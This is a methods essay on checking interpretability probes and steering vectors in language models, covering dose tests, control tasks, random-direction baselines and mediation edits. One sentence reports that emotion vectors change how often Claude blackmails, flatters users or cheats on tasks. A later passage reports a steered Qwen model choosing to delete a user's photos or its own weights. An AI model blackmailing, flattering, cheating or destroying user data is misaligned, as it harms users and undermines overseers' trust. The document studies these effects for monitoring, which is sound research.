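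If the model's activations respond to danger, they bend at the limit, and the readout along a random direction usually bends slightly too. About half of all random directions will bend the right way. It is therefore better evidence to compare the size of the danger effect along the probe's direction with its size along many random directions than to rely on the shape of the curve alone.

### The same design as a regression

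With several series, a regression can use all the readouts at once instead of only the endpoints. For series *s* and number *x*,

$$p_{sx}=a_s+\beta_D D_{sx}+\beta_N\log_2\frac{x}{1000}+\beta_L L_{sx}+\varepsilon_{sx}$$

Here *a*ₛ is the template's own level, *D* is the danger score, *L* is the token count and *ε* is the residual. The table's readouts contain no noise, so the regression recovers exactly the coefficients that generated them, 0.020 for *β*_D and 0.005 for *β*_N.

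These prompts can't be used to estimate *β*_L because they all have the same number of tokens. Running each prompt a second time with twenty neutral tokens at the start makes length vary. Since the extra tokens appear equally often at every dose, length isn't correlated with danger or number size.

A regression can separate two terms only if they vary differently across the prompts. If danger rose by one point at every doubling, its scores would be 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same as those for number size. The regression could then estimate the sum of the two effects but not each effect separately.

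In the low-limit series, danger and number size have a correlation of 0.94, and only the bend at 2000 mg distinguishes them. Across all four series, the correlation drops to 0.13 after allowing for each template's level. If each readout has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of *β*_D is 1.83σ with the low-limit series alone and 0.40σ with all four. Four copies of the low-limit series would only reduce it to 0.91σ, so most of the improvement comes from making danger and number size vary separately.

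This calculation omits the largest source of error, the possibility that each template has its own slope as well as its own level. With only one wording per series, a regression can't separate such a slope from an effect of meaning. The researcher therefore needs several wordings of the whole set and should compute one danger effect for each wording.

The regression also depends on the danger score being roughly right. Scoring danger by doublings above the limit is a guess, and real harm may start well above the limit. Asking people to rate the danger of each prompt would give a better score, if they do so before anyone looks at the readouts.

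Matching prompts is safer than using regression to correct for differences between them. In the gambling study *Representation Without Control*, statistical controls removed most of the link between projection and wager. They hardly changed the link between projection and a five-point risk rating, which went from +0.136 to +0.134, though its *p*-value rose from 0.021 to 0.053. Between matched prompts, the projection's correlation with the risk rating was only 0.001.

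### Control tasks

Unlike a probe trained on doses, an emotion vector built from stories can't have memorised the doses, because they weren't in the data used to build it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much of a trained probe's performance might come from memorisation.

Their probes read a word's grammatical category from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 categories at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

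| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels. Selectivity also changed which ELMo layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

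For a probe trained on doses, a control task could assign arbitrary danger values to the numbers, such as 3, 0, 2 and 1 for 1000, 2000, 4000 and 8000. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these values and tests it on new templates. If the control probe does as well as the real one, the real probe's accuracy may come from recognising four individual numbers. This check matters when there are few values and many dimensions. Cacioli's probe for log size fitted perfectly at every layer, so the fit gave no basis for choosing a layer.

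Selectivity can also be measured for quantities. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) subtract the R² on a control task from the R² on the real task. They draw the control task's arbitrary values from the distribution of the real values, so both tasks have the same spread.

Low selectivity can be interpreted in more than one way. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe whose accuracy on arbitrary grammatical labels was 74.48 percent, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the activations may themselves help with the control task of predicting arbitrary labels, so success on it may not be due entirely to the probe. *Information-Theoretic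 Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. For instance, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task.

Both criticisms concern what selectivity shows about the probe. Whether or not they are right, a high score on arbitrary danger values is a warning in a dose test, because recognising the number is enough to produce that score.

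### Matched and shuffled controls

Shuffling labels completely also destroys any link between the labels and a confound, which can make the null too easy to beat. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so position is a confound, and the control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still scored higher than their shuffled versions, with average AUROC differences of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

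He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, apply the same idea to several confounds at once. They tested whether probes could identify 35 categories of words, such as animals, from the weights that the small model Pythia-160M uses to score each possible next token. Common words, short words and capitalised words might be easy to pick out for other reasons. The researchers therefore compared each probe with three controls:

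- a probe given only such properties of the token, including its frequency and length;
- probes for random sets of tokens with matching properties;
- probes trained after shuffling the labels among tokens with similar properties.

Early in training, at step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both the matched-random and the shuffled scores, and by step 1000 all 35 did.

The researchers ran 20 permutations of each kind per category, so the real score is one of 21. If the labels made no difference, each score would be equally likely to be the highest. The *p*-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, however far the real score exceeds the others. Correcting a 5 percent threshold for 35 separate tests would require at least 699 permutations per category. He and colleagues instead treat the comparison as a check for confounds.

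The design of a dose test can limit how small its *p*-value can be. With six wordings, a researcher could swap the labels "low limit" and "high limit" within each wording, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. The smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/64, however many random swaps the computer draws. To build a matched null for the emotion vector itself, the researcher would shuffle the emotion labels only among stories on the same topic, so that each null vector keeps whatever the topics contribute.

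He and colleagues also found leakage between training and test data. In their original split, 37 percent of the category members in the test set had a variant of the same word in the training set, such as "dog" and "Dog". When they put all variants of a word in the same set, the final median accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and accuracy for one category dropped to chance.

The risk that a probe learns the answers itself is especially high with numbers. On questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 on Pythia-6.9B before the model had received any training. Each pair of numbers was kept on one side of the train-test split, but individual numbers could appear on both, so a probe could learn a value for each. A probe trained on doses should therefore also be run on an untrained model, which can't know which doses are dangerous. The test set should contain both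 numbers and templates that are absent from the training set.

### Three sets of prompts

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, built a set of controls into the measurement itself. The study examines how individual neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing code, respond to elements of the programming language Python. Each element has three sets of prompts. For the "for" loop, they are:

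- code with a real "for" loop;
- code with the token "for" in another role, such as in a comment, a string or a name;
- ordinary code.

Subtracting the average response to the second set from the average response to the first removes what the token alone contributes. The unit is how much each neuron normally varies at that kind of position, measured on the third set.

The equivalent sets for a dose test would be messages reporting an overdose, messages with the same numbers in a harmless role, and ordinary user messages. If the "afraid" readout had a standard deviation of 0.025 over ordinary messages, the danger effect of 0.040 in the low-limit series would equal 1.6 standard deviations. That figure is more useful for setting an alarm threshold than a cosine difference alone.

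Wilam generated the prompts automatically, choosing names, length and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 Python files, and did so twice to see how much the results changed. Of the nine checks that follow, two determine whether the measurement is usable, and the other seven limit what one can conclude from it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Passed for all 31 elements tested; the real response was at least 7.2 times the null's 95th percentile |
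| Two halves of the same set compared | Passed for all 31; at least 6.0 times |
| Repeat with new prompts | Median cosine similarity of 0.986 between the two results |
| Prompt length | More than 5 percent of neurons were length-sensitive for eight elements, and 49 percent for "for" |
| Matching of surrounding code | Failed for all eight elements tested; the median largest difference was 0.37 and the limit 0.15 |

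The design also required at least 80 percent of prompts to have the same token at the readout position. Of 188 elements, 19 failed because the tokenizer had merged or split the symbols differently.

The matching failed even though the generator was supposed to match the surrounding code, so a researcher who asks a language model to write prompts of equal length should count the tokens afterwards. The two successful nulls are weaker evidence than they look, because shuffled labels can be easy to beat. Linear probes on the trained model separated the first two sets with a median accuracy of about 0.999, against 0.50 for shuffled labels. Because their accuracy was so close to perfect, it could hardly distinguish one element from another.

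Wilam also reports three misleading results caused by the method. One came from redrawing names and surrounding code while reusing the same eight basic forms of each element. The two versions agreed so closely that the estimated uncertainty was too small. Changing only the user's name or the kind of pain in a Tylenol template would also make the estimate too small, because the underlying sentence stays the same.

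The study covers one model and one programming language, and it tests categories rather than degrees. It is still an excellent example of how to check a probe before using it, and no published dose test has checked its probe nearly as thoroughly.

### Fixing choices and reporting failures

Controls don't help much if the researcher can choose the vector, layer or templates after seeing which ones pass. The simplest protection is to write down these choices in advance, along with the expected direction in each series, where each curve should bend and the smallest change that will count. The researcher can test options on a few templates, then freeze the design and run it once on new templates, ideally written by someone else.

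Predictions fixed in advance still need a matched control. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studied why the model Qwen3-4B prefers some numbers to others when any choice is acceptable. The experimenters altered single components once upwards and once downwards on each of 18 prompts. Beforehand, they predicted how each change would shift the preference between 17 and 23, and decided to count shifts of 0.05 log units or less as unresolved. At one of the two sites, a control component matched for how much it writes to the residual stream met the same directional prediction in 20 of 36 cases and went the other way in only two. The target component's effects were larger, but direction alone would not have distinguished it from the control. The paper also states which parts of its analysis came after the results were known.

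A dose test should report every series, including reversals and templates where the model misjudged the danger. Asking the model in a separate run which doses are safe shows which failures come from the probe rather than from the model's judgment. If researchers drop a template because its curve looks wrong, they are again choosing data after seeing the results, which the frozen design was meant to prevent.

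### Which controls to run first

The controls below are in rough order of how much they rule out for the effort.

| Control | What it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fixed in advance, every series reported | A trend found by searching | No extra computation |
| Same numbers, two safe limits | Number size, digits, tokens, frequency and length | Twice as many prompts |
| 1,000 random directions | A danger effect no larger than an arbitrary direction gives | Arithmetic on saved activations |
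| Series where more is better | A general response to larger numbers | New templates |
| Several independent wordings | A slope peculiar to one sentence | Writing time |
| Neutral text added | An effect of length or position | Twice as many prompts |
| Vectors from shuffled stories | A trend due to the topics or style of the stories | Rebuilding the vector many times |
| Harmless limits and rival vectors | Broken limits, urgency, injury and other neighbours | New texts for each rival |
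| Control task, untrained model | Recognition of individual numbers | More training; needed only for probes trained on doses |

A modest claim would be that a particular probe tracks how far a dose exceeds its safe limit, not the size of the number. Supporting it requires at least the two drugs and the water series, each in six independent wordings and at four amounts, for a total of 72 prompts. It also requires 1,000 random directions for comparison, and all choices must be fixed in advance. The danger effect should be positive in all six wordings and larger than the effect along at least 99 percent of the random directions, and the two drugs' curves should diverge at doses between the drugs' two safe limits.

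A claim that the probe measures fear, or even danger in general, needs much more evidence. The researcher should add the remaining controls that apply and use new wordings written by someone else. Some series should contain no numbers and, like Keeman's scenes, no emotion words, so that only the events convey the degree. The "afraid" readout would have to rise more than the readouts for the closest rival concepts, across several kinds of danger. Repeating the test on a second model would show whether the result is specific to the first.

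## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe could pass all of these controls and still read something that has no effect on what the model does. A speedometer follows a car's speed accurately, but turning its needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. Researchers test whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes.

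### Steering and what to compare it with

Steering adds a vector to the activations at chosen layers and tokens while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+s\,R\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here *R* is the average length of an activation at that layer and *s* is the steering strength, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Sofroniew and colleagues use this scale, but other studies use different units, so a strength of 1 can mean quite different things in two papers.

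Almost any push of that size changes the output somewhat, so the usual comparison is with random directions of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used eight random directions per model and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from their average effect. Testing against zero would have been too lenient, because the standard error shrinks as prompts and settings are added, until even a trivial effect is significant. Adding them doesn't shrink the spread among random directions.

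They also pushed in both directions along each vector and took the difference between the two effects. If a positive push raises a wager by 8 francs and a negative push raises it by 6, only the 2-franc difference depends on the sign, and the rest is a general disturbance.

Vectors for unrelated concepts make a stricter comparison than random directions, which carry little meaning. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had seven models describe two made-up zones. They added a pleasant or unpleasant vector while the model processed the passages about one zone, switched the steering off, and asked the model to choose a zone. In the five models with a clear effect, the pleasantness vector moved the choice more than vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow did.

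### Preferences in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the model chooses the higher-scoring activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then read the emotion vectors on the tokens that described each activity. The "blissful" readout correlated with the scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" readout at −0.74.

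To test whether the vectors affect the choices, they steered half the activities with each of 35 emotion vectors in turn, at strength 0.5 across the middle layers. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the shift in scores correlated at 0.85 with the readout's original correlation with preference. A general disturbance would not raise preferences for pleasant emotions and lower them for hostile ones.

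The effect is also large. If the overall average stays fixed, as in standard Elo, raising half the activities by 212 points lowers the rest by 212. A steered activity that had an even chance of being chosen over an unsteered one would then be chosen about 92% of the time.

These are answers to questions about preference, and such answers can change even when a model's behavior doesn't. Kocielnik and colleagues steered four models with vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers or of personality traits. These vectors moved questionnaire answers beyond the random range in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but they moved choices on two gambling tasks beyond that range in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own gambling choices moved the gambling in all 16 cases but hardly changed the questionnaire answers. Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that emotion vectors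 also affect how often Claude blackmails, flatters users or cheats on tasks is therefore more relevant to monitoring.

### The same relation reversed in Llama

Hong's blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026) describes the same preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was stronger than in Claude but had the opposite sign (−0.962). Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. The shifts were tiny. The "content" vector lowered preference for the steered activities by 4.6 points on average, and "hostile" raised it by 0.7.

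Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, suggesting that a pleasant vector raises the scores of helpful activities but lowers those of unsafe, misaligned and aversive ones so much that the average falls. This is arithmetically possible. Those three categories make up 12 of the 32 steered activities, so if the other 20 gained 5 points each, the 12 would have to lose about 21 each to produce the reported fall. Testing the explanation would require a breakdown by category, but the post gives only average shifts.

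In an earlier run on the same model, using 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, Hong found a correlation of 0.868, with the expected sign for all ten vectors tested. Llama's safety training was the same in both runs, so it can't by itself explain why the sign changed. Some difference in the procedure must also have contributed.

Hong's explanation doesn't account for the small shifts well either. Llama's scores span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which is too small a difference to explain the 46-fold gap between 4.6 and 212. Hong adds that steering would change the choice probabilities less because Llama's preferences are weak, but weak preferences are easier to shift. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of a choice raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but one of 0.90 only to 0.94.

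A more likely reason is that Hong steered only at layer 21 of 32, which left just the last third of the network to carry the change from the activity's tokens to the answer. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the layers where they read pain best were too late for steering to have any effect, and Cacioli's study of numbers found a similar mismatch between layers.

The correlation could be tight even if steering barely changed the scores. Hong steered with the 35 vectors whose readouts correlated most strongly with preference, and these probably fall into a pleasant group and an unpleasant one. If the pleasant vectors lower the scores slightly and the unpleasant ones raise them slightly, the correlation will be close to −1. If they do the opposite, it will be close to 1. As with the straight-line null for dose curves, only the sign and size of the shifts are informative. Hong's pass mark used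 the absolute value of the correlation, so the result counted as a pass even though its sign was reversed.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also reports reversals. Ordinary steering vectors built from contrasting examples had the opposite of the intended effect on three of four tasks. The paper attributes this to the parts of the vector that lie along directions of high curvature, where the effect of a push changes quickly as the push grows. Removing those parts gave the most controllable vector. Nobody has tried this on Hong's vectors, but it would be an easy check.

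### A good readout with no clear effect

In *Representation Without Control*, the readout worked well but steering did not. The probe for realised versus paper outcomes gave the realised prompt the higher reading in 91 percent of 756 validation pairs, and in 26 of 28 pairs written by a different language model. Higher projections correlated with larger wagers across prompts, but this correlation almost vanished after controls for prompt features, and also within matched pairs.

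The researchers then steered Gemma 3 4B along the same direction, towards "realised" with positive values and towards "paper" with negative ones:

| Steering | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every row. At a strength of 50, a push in either direction raised the average wager by about 10 francs, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The effects of the two directions differed by less than 5 francs, and this difference had the opposite sign to the raw correlation.

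The pushes may have been too weak. The paper argues against this because even a weak push should reverse its effect when its sign changes, but the changes from a very weak push may be mostly noise. On the wager prompts, the natural difference in projection between realised and paper versions averaged 137. If the steering values are in the same units, only the push of 150 exceeded it.

Steering did slightly change how the model classified the scenarios. The share it labelled "realised" rose from 14.0 to 19.8 percent at +100 and fell to 12.0 percent at −100. Some of these prompts, however, contained the instruction twice by mistake. The direction may represent "realised" without much influencing the wager. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one token, so another way of steering might still have worked.

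### A strong effect that the readout doesn't predict

Steering can also change a model's reply when the natural rise in the readout does not. This can happen when the vector combines something the dose changes with something the model uses. Suppose a "fear" vector is (0.6, 0.8), and only the second coordinate affects the reply. If a larger dose raises just the first coordinate by 1, the readout rises by 0.6 and the reply stays the same. Steering one unit along the vector raises the second coordinate by 0.8, which changes the reply. The dose test and the steering test both succeed, even though the coordinate raised by the dose has no effect on the reply.

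Steering is also much stronger than the effect of the Tylenol prompts. The readouts in that test spanned only about 0.16 of an activation's length, while a steering strength of 0.5 adds about three times that at each steered layer. The two experiments also used different tokens and layers. The Tylenol readout came from the colon before the reply, about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the preference experiment steered the tokens of the activities in the middle layers.

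Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain vector to 25 models while the models continued 50 neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. Each prompt ended in "I feel:". The output changed progressively with the vector's strength. Negative values produced calm or concerned text, 0.5 produced phrases about being trapped or suffocating, and higher values produced statements of loneliness, failure and worthlessness. At a strength of 3, most models produced repetition or nonsense.

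The team then had Qwen 2.5 32B choose between two buttons, after fine-tuning it to stop denying that it had internal states. The table shows how often it chose the harmful button under each kind of steering.

| Harmful option and alternative | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
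| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The fear vector had no more effect than random directions. The sadness vector had a large effect when the alternative was to do nothing, so only the comparisons with a lamp clearly distinguish sadness from pain. Accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69 percent, which is evidence against a general breakdown.

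Averages over random directions can hide a few with large effects, so the team also tested 100 individually. On each of these four comparisons, at most 5 of the 100 matched the pain vector, which gives a *p*-value of at most 6/101, or 0.06. On five other buttons that caused harm but were also said to relieve the model's pain, 22 of the 100 did at least as well overall, so the *p*-value is 0.23. The evidence that the effect is specific to pain is much stronger for the four comparisons than for these five buttons.

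When the team asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful one in both answers on 52 percent of prompts, so its choices don't show a preference for harm either.

The most relevant result for dose tests comes from 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model. Such conversations raise the pain readout without steering, but the model chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 trials. The readout could still affect milder choices, because the button is an extreme option and the natural rise may be much smaller than the rise from steering. Even so, the effects of steering do not show what an ordinary rise in the readout will do.

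### Why stronger steering can do less

A steering curve often levels off or reverses, even when the vector does affect behaviour. Part of the reason is that each layer normalises its input before using it. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and lies at a right angle to the steering vector. After normalisation, the components are:

| Steering strength | Along the steering vector | Along the original activation |
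|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Raising the dose from 4 to 8 hardly changes the component along the steering vector, but it halves what remains of the original activation, including any information about the prompt. In Tagliabue and colleagues' experiment, the pain vector was about 0.6 times as long as the activation at the steered layer. The highest setting added three times this vector, or about 1.8 times the activation's length, and most models unsurprisingly became incoherent.

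*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that strong steering also gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training. The best strength may also differ between prompts. If some prompts respond at a strength where others have already collapsed, the average across prompts rises and then falls, even if no single prompt follows that curve.

The scale of measurement also matters. Kocielnik and colleagues score answers by their log-odds, which have no upper limit, but the number of cards a model can turn over in a game is limited. They saw a ceiling only on the gambling tasks. They also found that random directions became much more disruptive at high strength. As strength rose from 1 to 8, the disturbance to questionnaire answers grew five- to ninefold, and the disturbance to gambling grew two- to sevenfold. If a vector's raw effect grows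 fourfold while the random effect grows sixfold, the vector's effect relative to random directions falls by a third. A comparison with random directions tested only at low strength would miss this.

Increasing the strength did not make the failed vectors work, either. Between strengths of 0.5 and 8, the trait vectors' average effect on gambling stayed within the range of effects from random directions.

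Berg and Kaiser set a maximum strength for each model before testing its choices, using two checks:

- **Coherence:** at least 75 percent of the steered passages must pass filters for very short text, repetition and limited vocabulary.
- **Arrival:** when the model processes the steered passages again without steering, their readout on the pleasantness vector must have shifted in the intended direction.

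The highest strength that passed both ranged from 0.15 of an activation's typical length in Gemma 3 27B to 0.70 in Mistral Small 24B. A strength of 0.5 for every model would have been too high for five of the seven. Setting the limit this way also prevents a researcher from choosing the strength that gives the best result.

These checks don't guarantee that the effect will rise steadily with dose. In Gemma, the effect on choice shrank at the largest doses, and the model tended to avoid whichever zone had received steering, pleasant or not. Berg and Kaiser therefore also asked the model which zone it would avoid and combined that answer with its choice, so that a bias for or against naming the steered zone would cancel. On this combined measure, the pleasantness vector scored higher than all 24 random directions in every model, although in Qwen3 32B the whole effect came from the "avoid" question.

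A steering effect can also appear only in a narrow range of strengths. At half the strength used for the button choices, Tagliabue and colleagues' model mostly chose as it did without steering. At 1.5 times that strength, the pattern reversed with the position of the buttons.

### Removing what the dose changed

A mediation test would connect the dose test directly to behaviour. It removes the change that the dose produced, rather than adding an arbitrary amount of the vector, and measures how much of the change in behaviour disappears as a result.

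Let *x*₀ be a safe dose and *x* a dangerous one in the same template, and let **v̂** be the concept vector scaled to length 1. The edited activation is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x)=\mathbf{h}(x)-\big[(\mathbf{h}(x)-\mathbf{h}(x_0))\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}\big]\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Its projection equals that of the safe dose, and everything at right angles to the vector stays as it was at the dangerous dose. Let *B* be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model tells the user to seek emergency help, and let *B̃* be its value after the edit. The share of the dose's effect that depends on the vector is

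$$M=\frac{B(x)-\tilde{B}(x)}{B(x)-B(x_0)}$$

Suppose *B* is −2 at 1000 mg and 3 at 8000 mg. If the edit lowers the value at 8000 mg only to 2.5, *M* is 0.5/5, or 10 percent, and the model's warning hardly depends on the "afraid" readout. If the edit lowers that value to −1, *M* is 4/5, or 80 percent.

The reverse edit adds the same change to the safe prompt. This is a form of steering that uses the exact size, layer and token from the dose series. If the model has a second route from the dose to the warning, removing the change may have little effect even though adding it has a large one.

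An edit at the colon in one layer may also fail because later layers can use the number again. The researcher should therefore repeat the edit at all later layers and at every token from the number onwards. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the extent of the removal matters. When they removed other families of risk vectors from a steering vector before adding it, the vector kept most of its effect on gambling. When they removed those families from the activations at every layer and token, the effect fell to 61 percent for vectors built from task instructions and 40 percent for those built from the model's own choices.

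Removal on that scale can also disrupt other things the model does. When the same team removed twelve directions for features such as quantities and answer format, steering no longer affected the questionnaire answers. Steering still had its effect when they removed the same number of random directions. But removing the feature directions also changed the answers without steering, so it may have damaged the model's ability to answer at all. In a Tylenol series, one could check that the edited model still repeats the dose correctly.

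The reset value also matters. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) resets the component along its vector to the average rather than zero, which avoids removing an offset that all the prompts share. In a dose series, it is better to reset the component to its value at the safe dose, because the edit then removes only what the dose added.

The test needs random controls that change the activations by a similar amount. A dose changes the projection onto a random direction very little, so removing that change would do almost nothing. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares removing a seven-dimensional emotion subspace from activations with removing random seven-dimensional subspaces, and adjusts the removals so that they change the activations by similar amounts. The paper cautions that changes of equal size can still have different effects in later layers.

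The measure of behaviour also needs care. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), removing emotion directions while models wrote stories cut emotion words by 17 percent on average, but the share of stories that a judge considered emotional fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The "angry" direction was closely tied to closing quotation marks in all eight models. Removing it eliminated the dialogue, and the anger appeared in the narration instead. A count of words expressing fear in the Tylenol replies could fall while the medical advice stayed the same.

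None of these studies removes a change that a graded series of prompts produced, and no published dose test appears to have done so. A good first test would use the pair of invented drugs with different safe limits, since 4000 mg is over the limit for only one of them. Swapping the readouts of the dangerous and safe prompts would show whether the difference in the model's warnings depends on the readout, without changing the number in either prompt.
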